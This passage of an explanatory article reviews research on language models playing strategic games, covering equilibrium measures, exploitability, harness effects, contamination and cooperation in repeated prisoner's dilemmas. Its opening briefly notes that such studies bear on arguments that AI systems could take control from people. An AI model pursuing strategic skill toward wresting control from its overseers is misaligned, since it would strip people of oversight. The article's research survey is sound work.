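# How language models perform in strategic games, negotiations and wargames

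## How is a language model's play in a game measured?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Economists have long used its small, well-understood games to observe how people cooperate, compete and bargain. Researchers now have language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games, as well as card games, negotiations and simulated wars. They do this partly because companies have begun to let models shop and negotiate for customers, so how a model plays affects what people gain or lose. The other reason is AI safety. Arguments that AI systems might take control from people depend on such systems being good strategists, and researchers might be able to tell from their play in games whether they are.

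### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

A game consists of players, the moves each can make, and a payoff for each player under every combination of moves. A payoff is a number, such as points or dollars, that represents how good the outcome is for that player. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gave 25 models the version below as one of 38 games.

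| Outcome | Points for Player 1 | Points for Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 3 |
| **Only Player 1 defects** | 5 | 0 |
| **Only Player 2 defects** | 0 | 5 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 1 |

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent's strategy. In this game, defecting is always the best response, because it scores 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. The only Nash equilibrium of this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point, although mutual cooperation would give each 3.

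Equilibrium is a much better measure of play in zero-sum games than in mixed-motive games. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. When a zero-sum game has two players, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, and no strategy guarantees more. The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, since the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two players who stick to equilibrium in it each earn a third of what two cooperators earn, and it is far from obvious that they have played better.

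Players of a repeated game meet for several rounds and can react to earlier moves, which makes promises and retaliation possible. If both know how many rounds there will be, game theorists solve the game by backward induction, working from the last move to the first. In a ten-round game, a self-interested player defects in round ten because there are no later rounds to affect. Nothing done in round nine can then change round ten, so the player defects in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not play like this. In the experiments that Affonso cites, 10 to 20 per cent still cooperate in the final round. The economist David Kreps and colleagues also showed in 1982 that early cooperation can be rational for a player who is unsure whether the opponent is purely self-interested.

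### What the model reads

A language model takes in text and returns text, so the experimenter has to write out the payoff table in words. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, built each prompt from three blocks, a design Affonso later adopted. The first block contains the rules, which give the number of rounds and each player's payoff for every combination of moves. The second is a history of the moves and payoffs in every round so far, and the third is a request for a move. A program sends this text to the model, reads the move from the answer, works out the payoffs, adds a line to the history and sends the whole text again. The history is the model's only memory of the game and of its opponent's behavior.

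Small choices in a prompt's wording matter a good deal. Many texts discuss the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that sees the words "cooperate" and "defect" may respond to those words instead of the payoffs. Akata and colleagues therefore called the two options F and J. Affonso drew from six pairs of letters, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used the colours blue and yellow. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately keeps the usual labels and names the game in its prompts. A second version swaps the payoffs, so that "cooperate" has the consequences that "defect" normally has, and a model that goes by the label will choose against its own interest.

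Experimenters also shuffle the order in which the options appear. Akata and colleagues left several smaller open models out of their main experiments because these chose the first option listed more than 95 per cent of the time. Newer models still favour the first option when the payoffs give no reason to prefer either. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models released in 2026 on an ordinary game of matching pennies. As row player, Google's Gemma 4 chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies, and the other five did so in at least 96 per cent of theirs. Averaged over both orders, each option still got about half the choices, which is the equilibrium share, so shuffling can make a model's average match equilibrium play even when the model almost always picks the first option.

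Affonso's finding that models come close to equilibrium in matching pennies is open to some doubt, because the experiment reshuffled the options every round. A model that always chose the first option would have produced the same result, since the shuffling would have randomized its choices.

Prompts also differ in whether they set a goal. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tells the model to choose "ONLY to maximize your total points", while Foster lists the earnings and leaves the model to decide how much they matter. A model that scores low because it was generous has failed at its task only if it was told to maximise its score. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) shows the last five rounds with running totals and adds comprehension questions to check that the model has understood the rules. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*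 (2025) tried several wordings in a pilot study and kept the one that gave the most consistent results. This is a sensible way to get a stable measurement, but the published numbers then don't show how sensitive the results are to wording.

### Who plays on the other side

The simplest opponent is a fixed program. Affonso used thirteen of them in the prisoner's dilemma, including always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Every model faces the same strategy, and the experimenter can work out the best response by hand. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, a player who always defects scores 50 points against always-cooperate, which is the maximum. Against tit-for-tat, the same player scores only 14, while a player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last scores the maximum of 32. The gap between 14 and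 32 measures something like skill, provided the model knew, or could have found out, which program it was playing.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) separately tests two abilities, finding out an opponent's strategy and working out the best reply to it. Its software generates new two-player betting games with hidden cards. Three models wrote complete strategy programs for 20 of these games, and other models then played against the programs on identical deals, with and without the program's strategy printed in the rulebook. For five games where the exact best response could be computed, the paper scores play from 0 (the worst possible response) to 1 (the best). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the strategy in view, which is perfect play within sampling error, and 0.81 without it. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, scored 0.53 both times. Since seeing the strategy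 didn't raise Llama's score, its trouble was probably in working out the reply, though the intervals around its scores are wide.

Models can also play against a copy of themselves (self-play) or a different model (cross-play). Shadarevian and colleagues ran a tournament of twelve models in which each pair played every deal twice, swapping seats so that neither model always had the better one. They fitted a strength α to each model, such that the expected margin in chips between models i and j is αᵢ − αⱼ. A rating like this ranks the models but doesn't measure how far they are from good play, since the best model in a weak pool may still play badly. Affonso found that in mixed-motive games, cooperative models cooperate less when they meet defectors, so a model's cooperation rate in cross-play depends partly on which models it plays.

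For small zero-sum games, a computer can find an equilibrium strategy and play it. No opponent can do better against it on average than the value of the game, and researchers can score each move by its regret, the payoff lost compared with the best move available at that point. However, an equilibrium opponent gains from bad moves but not from predictable ones. In matching pennies, it shows heads half the time at random, so every strategy breaks even against it on average, including always showing heads.

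Some experiments test models against people, since those are the opponents that deployed models will meet. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people to play ten rounds each of two games against GPT-4. One group faced the plain model, and the other faced a version that had to predict the person's next move before choosing its own. In the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to pick the same option but disagree about which, people earned more with the predicting version. In the prisoner's dilemma, their scores hardly differed between the two versions. Such experiments are slow and expensive, so there are few of them, and this one covers only a single model from 2023, which is now old.

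Human results also serve as a benchmark, but a model can match them and still play badly. Foster raised one of the row player's prizes in matching pennies to eight times the base amount. In equilibrium, the row player still picks each option half the time, which leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. With reasoning switched on, all six models picked the option with the big prize at least 95 per cent of the time. People picked it 96 per cent of the time in the experiment that Foster copied, so both the models and the people were badly exploitable.

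### Exploitability, with an example

Exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent can win against a strategy than against equilibrium play. Suppose one player in matching pennies, with a stake of 1, shows heads at random 60 per cent of the time. An opponent who knows this and wins on a match should show heads every time. The opponent then wins 60 per cent of rounds and loses 40 per cent, for an average gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round. Equilibrium play loses nothing on average in this game, so the first player's exploitability is 0.2. In general, a player who shows heads with probability *p* loses an average of |2*p* − 1| per round to the best response, which is zero only at *p* = 1/2.

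Published figures need some care, because authors scale them differently. A common starting point is the sum of what both players could gain by switching to a best response, which the literature calls NashConv. If *u*(*p*, *q*) is the first player's payoff when the players use strategies *p* and *q*, then

NashConv(*p*, *q*) = max over *p*′ of *u*(*p*′, *q*) − min over *q*′ of *u*(*p*, *q*′).

The same play can get different scores under different measures. If the 60 per cent player meets an opponent who mixes evenly, the first term is 0 and the second is −0.2, so NashConv is 0.2. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) halves NashConv, which gives 0.1. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) divides NashConv by twice the range of payoffs, which gives 0.05.

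To apply these measures to a language model, the experimenter needs the model's probabilities. *Equilibrium Residuals* has the model write down a probability for every row and column of the payoff matrix, then calculates the results from those. This tests whether a model can find a good mix, but not whether it would play one. Foster instead put the same question to each model many times, in fresh conversations, and counted the choices. Such counts vary by chance, which can look like a weakness in the player. A fair coin may easily land heads 55 times in 100, and an opponent fitted to those same tosses would appear to win 0.1 per round from a player with no weakness. To avoid this, Foster chose the opponent's best response using half of the replies and measured its earnings on the other half.

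A player can show heads exactly half the time and still be predictable. One who strictly alternates between heads and tails loses every round to anyone who notices the pattern. Foster ran a separate task, with no opponent, in which the models had to choose between two options with equal probability and could see their previous choices. Five of the six models chose a given option 49 to 55 per cent of the time, but they did so by switching options in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions. At matching pennies with a stake of 1, an opponent who always bet on a switch would win an average of 0.6 per round against a player who switched 80 per cent of the time, and 0.98 against one who switched 99 per cent of the time.

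### Competence, disposition and harness

A result in a game can reflect a model's strategic competence, its disposition, or the test harness. Strategic competence is how well the model pursues the game's goal, measured by payoff or distance from the best possible play. Disposition is what the model tends to do where competent players may differ, such as whether it cooperates, trusts or escalates. The harness is everything around the model in a test: the prompt, the memory, the tools, the list of permitted moves and the scoring.

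A cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma does not measure skill. A player who wants only points and knows which program it faces should cooperate nine times in a ten-round game against tit-for-tat, and never in one against always-defect. Perfect play over the two games therefore gives a cooperation rate of 45 per cent. A player who tosses a coin every round cooperates about 50 per cent of the time without understanding the game at all. The rates of Affonso's 25 models, which run from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, therefore cannot rank the models by skill in either direction.

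In experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection by the other player, even when the other player cooperated in every later round. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, but also point out that permanent defection is the equilibrium strategy when both sides know the number of rounds. When they told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected throughout, which earns the most points. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again, so what looked like a trait of the model depended on the prompt.

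Some designs help separate competence from disposition by giving the model an explicit goal or an opponent with a known best response. Researchers can also ask the model what it expects the other player to do before asking for its own move. In the Battle of the Sexes, Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round onwards but kept choosing the option it preferred, which lowered its own payoff. Foster found a similar gap between reasoning and choice in much newer models. In all 16 randomly sampled replies to game versions with a raised prize, Gemma 4 worked out the equilibrium mix correctly and then argued for picking one option outright.

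The harness deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because any test of an agent also tests its harness. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. In Foster's experiments, models told to choose one option with a stated probability, such as one in three, almost always took the likelier option, and their average error was between 15 and 19 percentage points. Once they could call a random-number generator, the error fell to 3 points or less, close to what perfect execution would show in samples of that size. Whether the models appear able to randomise therefore depends on whether the harness includes a random-number generator.

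The effects can be large in longer tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which five harnesses around the same model produced scores up to 27.4 points apart on non-game tasks. As the paper points out, such comparisons mean little until someone has measured how much a score varies when the same harness is run again. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) let Claude Opus 4.8 write its own tools and skills in addition to keeping a memory, and the model's score on interactive puzzle games without an opponent rose from 59.3 to 77.5.

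It is less certain whether a harness can change which model wins against an opponent. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) had models play strategy board games such as Splendor and 7 Wonders. DSV4-Flash led Qwen3.8-Flash by 58.3 to 33.3 per cent under one harness, but Qwen3.8-Flash led by 63.9 to 58.3 under another. This reversal may be due to chance, since it rests on 72 matches and the interval around the difference runs from −5.6 to 69.4 points. It is still a good reason to distrust a ranking from a single harness.

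### Scale, model generation and thinking budget

Strictly speaking, scale is the size of a model and the amount of computation used to train it. Akata and colleagues found that larger models generally outscored smaller ones across 144 simple games, but the models came from different companies and differed in much besides size. Developers of the leading models mostly do not publish the models' sizes. The cleanest test would compare models of several sizes from one family, trained in the same way at the same time.

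Most studies can observe whether a newer release plays better than an older one. A new release usually brings new data and training methods, and often more computation, so a gain between generations cannot be credited to size alone. Newer models also do not always play better. In the tournament of Shadarevian and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, one of three models added in September 2026, rated 0.72 chips per game against 0.64 for GPT-5.4, with overlapping intervals. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the three, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the spring at 0.45. All four were clearly ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, which rated −2.56. Dispositions need not follow any trend in skill. Affonso found that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's models and rose across Google's.

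The thinking budget is how much reasoning a model may write before it answers. It is the easiest of these quantities to test properly because an experimenter can change it without changing the model's weights. Shadarevian and colleagues tested four models at low and high reasoning effort, on identical deals against the same opponents. Each model won more chips at high effort, by 0.06 to 0.53 per game, but only the largest gain was statistically significant. More reasoning can also hurt. Foster asked Qwen3.8 to choose options at random with stated probabilities, without a random-number tool. Its average error was 9.1 percentage points when it answered at once and 18.4 when it reasoned first, because reasoning led it to choose the more likely option every time the probabilities were unequal.

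## Do models work out rational play or recall familiar games?

The texts used to train language models usually give the solutions to the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the Battle of the Sexes alongside the payoffs, so a model that picks the equilibrium move may have worked it out or may be repeating a textbook. Researchers call this problem contamination. Naming the moves with neutral letters such as F and J only partly solves it, because the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 are also familiar. Generating games that nobody has written about works better.

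### Anonymous matrices

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* tests models on two-player zero-sum games that have no names or stories. A program fills a payoff table, or matrix, with random whole numbers from −9 to 9, and the model must state a probability for every row and every column. In the small example below, each number is what the row player wins and the column player loses.

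| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −2 | 4 |

If the row player picks Row 1 with probability *p*, it wins an average of 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) against Column 1 and −*p* + 4(1 − *p*) against Column 2. Raising *p* increases the first average but lowers the second, so the row player guarantees itself the most by making them equal, at *p* = 0.6. By the same reasoning, the column player does best to pick each column with probability 0.5, and the row player then wins 1 point per game on average. The algebra is easy, but a model is unlikely to have seen the answer for this particular table.

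The researchers mainly tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used 50 games of each size and gave the model four attempts at each game. A game counted as solved if the best attempt had an exploitability below 0.10. On this paper's scale, that means the two players together could gain less than a fifth of the payoff range by switching to best responses. The table shows the percentage of games solved, with two simple rules for comparison.

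| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model as released** | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| **Model with three solved examples in the prompt** | 10 | 2 | 0 | not tested |
| **Rule: equal probability for every move** | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Rule: safest single move** | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| **Model trained on solved games** | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| **Model trained on exploitability scores** | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |

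One simple rule is to play the safest single move, the one whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule finds the equilibrium in about two thirds of random 2×2 zero-sum games, those in which neither player randomises at equilibrium. The released model solved less than half as many 2×2 games as the rule did, even with four attempts at each. It did worse when given solved examples, which the researchers take as a sign that it copied the pattern of the examples instead of calculating.

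The paper contrasts these failures with perfect play in textbook games and concludes that the model was recalling solutions. The failures are clear, but the contrast is weaker evidence of recall than it seems. The paper gives no table of results for the textbook games. Those it mentions, such as the prisoner's dilemma, are not zero-sum and can have a single move as the right answer, whereas the anonymous games require two full sets of probabilities. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from the anonymous games being harder. A cleaner test would keep a textbook game's payoffs and remove only its name.

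People also stray from equilibrium in unfamiliar games. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2024) analysed over 90,000 human decisions in more than 2,400 generated 2×2 games and found departures from equilibrium that depended on the kind of game. So straying from equilibrium in a new game doesn't by itself show that a player only knows textbook answers.

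### What training on small games changed

*Equilibrium Residuals* then trained the model on new 2×2 and 3×3 games, using two methods. In one, the model saw each matrix with its computed equilibrium. In the other, it proposed strategies and received a score for how exploitable they were, without ever seeing a solution. Success on 5×5 games, a size neither method had used, rose from 2 per cent to 61 per cent with the first method and 37 per cent with the second. The 37 per cent is an average of three training runs that scored 58, 40 and 14 per cent, so the second method is unreliable. These figures also count the best of four attempts, which makes the results look better. On the first attempt alone, the model trained on solved games succeeded on 33 per cent of 5×5 games and 12 per cent of 7×7 games, while the released model succeeded on none at either size.

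Memorised answers can't explain this improvement, because the test games were new and larger than any in training. The trained models also answered about as well when the researchers reordered the rows and columns or added a constant to every payoff, neither of which changes the game strategically. A small language model can evidently learn something like a general method for these games, even if it doesn't start with one.

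The method fails almost completely for both trained models at about 12×12. The three "regimes" of the paper's title are recall of named games, learned approximate calculation, and this breakdown in large games, which the paper calls output-interface failure. That name raises the objection that the model may be able to work out what to play but unable to write out two lists of twelve probabilities in the required format.

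The experiments give this objection only partial support. When the researchers padded 3×3 games with irrelevant text until the prompts were as long as those for 12×12 games, the success rate was still 83 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for real 12×12 games. They also hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding moves that a rational player would never choose. The model trained on solved games got 95 per cent of these right, so it could read a large table and write out the long lists. When they filled the rest of the table with random numbers instead, it got 6 per cent right.

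However, models do sometimes fail because their answers are in the wrong format. A version trained on games from 3×3 to 5×5 solved 62 per cent of 7×7 games, about twice the earlier figure, but never produced a valid answer at 12×12. Further versions learned to write out intermediate steps first. About 93 per cent of their 12×12 answers were valid, but they solved only 4 per cent of the games, so most of their failures came from calculation rather than format. Only 8 per cent of the larger Qwen3-32B's answers were valid, so we can't tell from its 1 per cent success rate whether size helps.

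### Quantal response equilibrium

A pass mark treats a near miss and a wild guess alike. Quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, assumes instead that players make mistakes, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability of a move *a* with expected payoff *U*(*a*) is

P(*a*) = exp(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*U*(*b*)),

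where the sum runs over all available moves *b*. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player almost always chooses the best move. With two moves whose payoffs differ by 1, a player with λ = 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and a player with λ = 2.5 picks it 92 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, each player's expected payoffs already allow for the other player's mistakes. To measure a model, researchers look for the λ that makes its observed moves most probable.

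*Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) estimated λ for seven models in two games. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages. The other was a bluffing game in which each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to hold that number or a higher one, and decides how high a claim to challenge. The first version of the paper reported λ between 0.05 and 0.61 for the models in the bluffing game, and 1.10 for one of them in the prisoner's dilemma. It compared these figures with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 from experiments on people, which made the models look less rational than humans.

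Pechon-Elkins and Chun later went back to the raw records and published a correction that removes the comparison with humans. The value of λ depends on the units of payoff. If every payoff in a game doubles, the λ that describes the same choices halves, so a human value from one game can't be meaningfully compared with a model's value from another. For the five models measured in the bluffing game, the corrected estimates range from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. These estimates are still hard to interpret, because assuming that each model had a fixed tendency to bluff predicted its other moves better than quantal response did.

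In the prisoner's dilemma, the corrected λ is practically 0 for all six models with usable data. A λ of 0 normally indicates random play, but the models cooperated in about 90% of their valid answers. The calculation treats each round as a separate game, in which defecting always gives a higher payoff, and λ can't go below 0. A player who nearly always cooperates therefore gets the same score as one who chooses at random. The low λ here reflects a tendency to cooperate rather than a lack of competence, and it can't show whether cooperating was a sensible plan for the repeated game.

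The correction also contains the best evidence that output format can distort results. The experiment limited each answer, including hidden reasoning, to 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, often reached the limit before it gave an answer, and the software then recorded a default move without warning. This happened in 78 per cent of Kimi's moves in the prisoner's dilemma, where the default was to defect, and in 99.5 per cent of its moves in the bluffing game.

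Constant defection does very well against cooperative opponents, so Kimi appeared to be the best strategist of the seven. The first version of the paper gave it the λ of 1.10 and credited it with choosing clever moments to defect. In a control auction, the default bid happened to equal the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer scored as a perfect bidder. A silent program default can make a model look good just as easily as it can make a good player look bad, which is the case people usually have in mind when they raise the format objection.

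### Levels of reasoning and the guessing game

Another way to measure strategic thinking is to count how many steps of "what will the others do?" a player works through. The standard test is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33, which economists call level-1 reasoning. A level-2 player expects the others to pick 33 and so picks 22. A level-*k* player picks 50 × (2/3)*ᵏ*, which is about 15 at level 3 and 10 at level 4, and approaches 0 as *k* increases. The Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, because if everyone picked the same higher number, any one player could win by going lower.

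However, 0 is a bad guess against ordinary people. In an experiment that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, people's guesses averaged 36.73, which puts the target at about 24.5. A player who joined a large group of such people and guessed 0 would miss by 24.5, while one who guessed 22 would miss by 2.5. The best strategy is to think about one step further than the group does on average, and each step beyond that makes the guess worse.

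*Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes a study in which Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, sixteen versions of the game. Each model answered each version 50 times. In the two-thirds game, the models' average guesses ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. The researchers told PsyPost that the models behaved "much more strategically than humans", meaning that the models' guesses were closer to the theoretical solution.

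Guessing closer to equilibrium isn't the same as playing better. When the target was half the average, people's guesses averaged about 27, so the winning number was about 13.5. Claude Sonnet 4's average guess of 12.72 was nearly perfect for that group. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.00, which was much further from the winning number despite being much closer to equilibrium.

The guessing game is also badly contaminated, since economists have written about it for decades. Changing the rules makes recall less useful, and the models handled some of the changed versions well. When the target depends on the highest guess instead of the average, people tend to guess higher, and so did models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

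The models did less well at explaining the two-player game, in which the lower guess always wins. If one player guesses 20 and the other 50, the average is 35 and two-thirds of it is 23.3, which is closer to 20. A player who guesses 0 can therefore never lose. The models did guess low, but Alekseenko and colleagues found no answer in which a model correctly explained why 0 can never lose. Instead, the models reasoned about what the opponent would probably guess, as players must in a larger group. They seem to have carried over a familiar procedure to a game that doesn't need it, although a model's written explanation may not accurately reflect how it reached its answer.

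### What models expect of their opponents

A low guess is a mistake only if the player should have expected higher guesses from others. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) therefore tested separately whether models can work out the best reply to a given expectation and what they expect when they aren't given one. The eight models included OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

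In the first part, the prompt stated the opponent's level of reasoning and the model had to find the best reply. Most of the models could do this even at fairly deep levels, and those built to reason before answering did clearly better than the rest. Errors were most common in the guessing game, mainly because of arithmetic. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5 per cent of the exact value. In the two-thirds game, for example, the exact level-4 guess is 9.88, so a model that followed the right steps but rounded along the way and got 9 would fail. Widening the margin to 10 per cent, which would accept 9, often improved the results meaningfully. The arithmetic objection is therefore largely right for this task, but it is weaker for anonymous matrices, where a margin of a fifth of the payoff range leaves plenty of room for rounding.

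The study also included a 6×6 matrix without a story, which requires no decimals and is unlikely to appear in any textbook. A player who expects the opponent to choose column K does best with row B. The opponent's best reply to B is column O, the best reply to O is row E, to E is column M, and to M is row A. A and M are best replies to each other, so the chain ends at an equilibrium. Most of the models could follow such chains. This is good evidence against pure recall, but only for an easy kind of game. Both players receive the same payoff in every cell, so their interests never conflict and each step only requires finding the largest number in a row or column.

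When the prompt didn't specify the opponent's level, most of the models stopped at level 3 or 4 in the guessing game, although many could reason at much higher levels. Their choices also depended on the opponent described in the prompt. Against people, the typical level was between 2 and 4, depending on the model. When the prompt said that the opponent was the model itself, all eight chose the equilibrium.

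A model that thinks fewer steps ahead against people is probably playing well. In the two-thirds game, level 2 gives a guess of 22, close to the target that Nagel's participants produced. Level 2 was the most common level against people for five of the eight models, including o3 and DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek V3 typically used level 4, a guess of about 10, which would lose to many level-2 players. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli suggest that the models learned from their training data how people tend to play. If so, recall is part of why they play this game well, because people's average guess of 37 can't be calculated from the rules.

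Reasoning in levels doesn't always reach a stable answer. In another of the study's games, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, where the best reply is 20, so the equilibrium requires players to randomise. The models mostly settled on one or a few numbers instead, a weakness that matters more in games with hidden cards.

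### Does reasoning depth grow with model size?

*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) combines levels of reasoning with quantal response to estimate a model's average depth of reasoning, τ. It assumes a population of players whose levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, so the share of players at level *k* is τ*ᵏ*e^−τ / *k*!. A level-*k* player expects the others to be a mix of lower levels, works out the expected payoff of each move, and then chooses by the quantal response formula with λ = γ*k*. Players at higher levels therefore make fewer mistakes, and level-0 players choose at random. Each language model played each of 13 small games 30 times, and Jia and colleagues then searched for the values of τ and γ that best explained its choices.

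OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 had the highest scores overall, but none led in every game. In the basic competitive game, o1 scored 4.74 and R1 only 0.08, while R1 led the basic cooperation game by 3.55 to 2.80. In the models' written reasoning, Jia and colleagues found that o1 usually looked for the move with the best worst case, which suits competition. R1 tended to assume that the opponent would pursue its own payoff without trying to do harm, which suits cooperation. The differences in τ may therefore reflect habits that fit some games better than others, rather than how many steps ahead a model can think.

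τ has a more basic problem. The paper's sample game with mixed motives is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from the table in the previous section. Defecting is the best reply at level 1 and every level above it, so the choices can't show whether a player thought one step ahead or four. The method would also give a depth near 0 both to a model that always cooperated and to one that chose at random. In a game with uncertain payoffs, five models share a τ of exactly 4.225, probably because all five made the same choice in every trial. That would show consistency, but not how deeply any of them had reasoned.

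Subject to these limits, the results give no sign that larger models reason more deeply. The version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, got a higher τ than the 405-billion-parameter version in 8 of the 13 games. The experiment Dolan describes points the other way. Across Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the small ones guessed about as high as people or higher, and the largest guessed much closer to 0.

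These two findings may be compatible. The guessing game has a famous answer, which a larger model may be more likely to know. A larger model may also be better at carrying out repeated steps of reasoning, and the trend in guesses alone can't separate the two explanations. Against human opponents, a guess of 2 is no better than a guess of 22.

More reasoning did not reliably help either. Jia and colleagues found that o1 and R1 wrote their shortest reasoning in the games where they did best. But a model may write more when a game is harder for it, so this doesn't show that long reasoning does harm. They tested the effect more directly by asking models to reason step by step, which raised τ for some models and lowered it for others. In the basic competitive game, Claude 3 Opus gained the most, correcting an error halfway through its working. GPT-4o lost the most because it started from a false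 assumption about its opponent and kept building on it.

The score also changes with details unrelated to the game. GPT-4o's estimated depth rose when the prompt described it as a woman. The models in the guessing experiment picked higher numbers when told to act as someone who was angry or who scored low on a test of reflective thinking. So a single depth score partly reflects the persona in the prompt.

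Nearly all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the exception, Qwen3.5-9B, is small. The evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 is indirect, but it makes pure recall less plausible. Shadarevian and colleagues tested models on generated card games whose solutions appear in no textbook, and GPT-6 Astra rated far above the older Llama 3.3 70B. Foster found that Gemma 4 correctly derived an equilibrium and then argued for a different choice, which suggests that the weak point in at least some newer models is now how they use the result rather than how they calculate it.

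## When do models cooperate and when do they defect?

A cooperation rate is hard to interpret without knowing how cooperation affects a player's score against that opponent. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always cooperating earns 30 points, always defecting earns 14, and defecting only in the last round earns the maximum of 32. A player who defects from round *k* onward earns 12 + 2*k* points, so starting one round earlier lowers the score by 2 points.

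A player who wants points therefore gives up only 2 by never defecting, but 18 by always defecting. A player who also cares about the other side may not consider never defecting a mistake. The two players together earn 60 points if both always cooperate, 59 if one defects in the last round, and 23 if one always defects.

### The first experiments

Akata and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest and badly in games that require coordination. They based this on its unforgiving play in the prisoner's dilemma and its failure to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes.

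*Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure versus contextual framing* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) tested how the story around a game affects the way models play. It put the same payoffs into different settings, such as a summit between heads of state or a chat between friends. GPT-3.5 responded mainly to the story, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded to the payoffs as well. These models are now old, but a 2026 benchmark described below shows that newer ones still respond strongly to stories.

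### The chance of meeting again

Defection is less attractive when the opponent can punish it later. Suppose the game continues with probability δ after each round, and the opponent plays grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Always cooperating earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average, and always defecting earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating therefore earns more if δ is above one half.

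*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested whether models respond to this. Each of its main tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic programs, a Google model and an OpenAI model. A tournament had five phases. In each phase, everyone played everyone else, and the types that scored well got more places in the next phase. The prompt told the models the chance that the game would end after each round and asked them to maximise their total score. The models made almost 32,000 decisions over seven tournaments.

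The table shows the results for the two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, next to the average points the formulas give against grim trigger.

| Chance of ending after each round | Points for always cooperating | Points for always defecting | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

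Gemini stopped cooperating when cooperation was no longer advantageous. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more, which was a mistake given its instructions. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75 per cent chance of the game ending but still gave as a reason for cooperating that it "could foster trust". GPT-4o mini lost all its places after the second phase, and Gemini ended with 16 of the 24.

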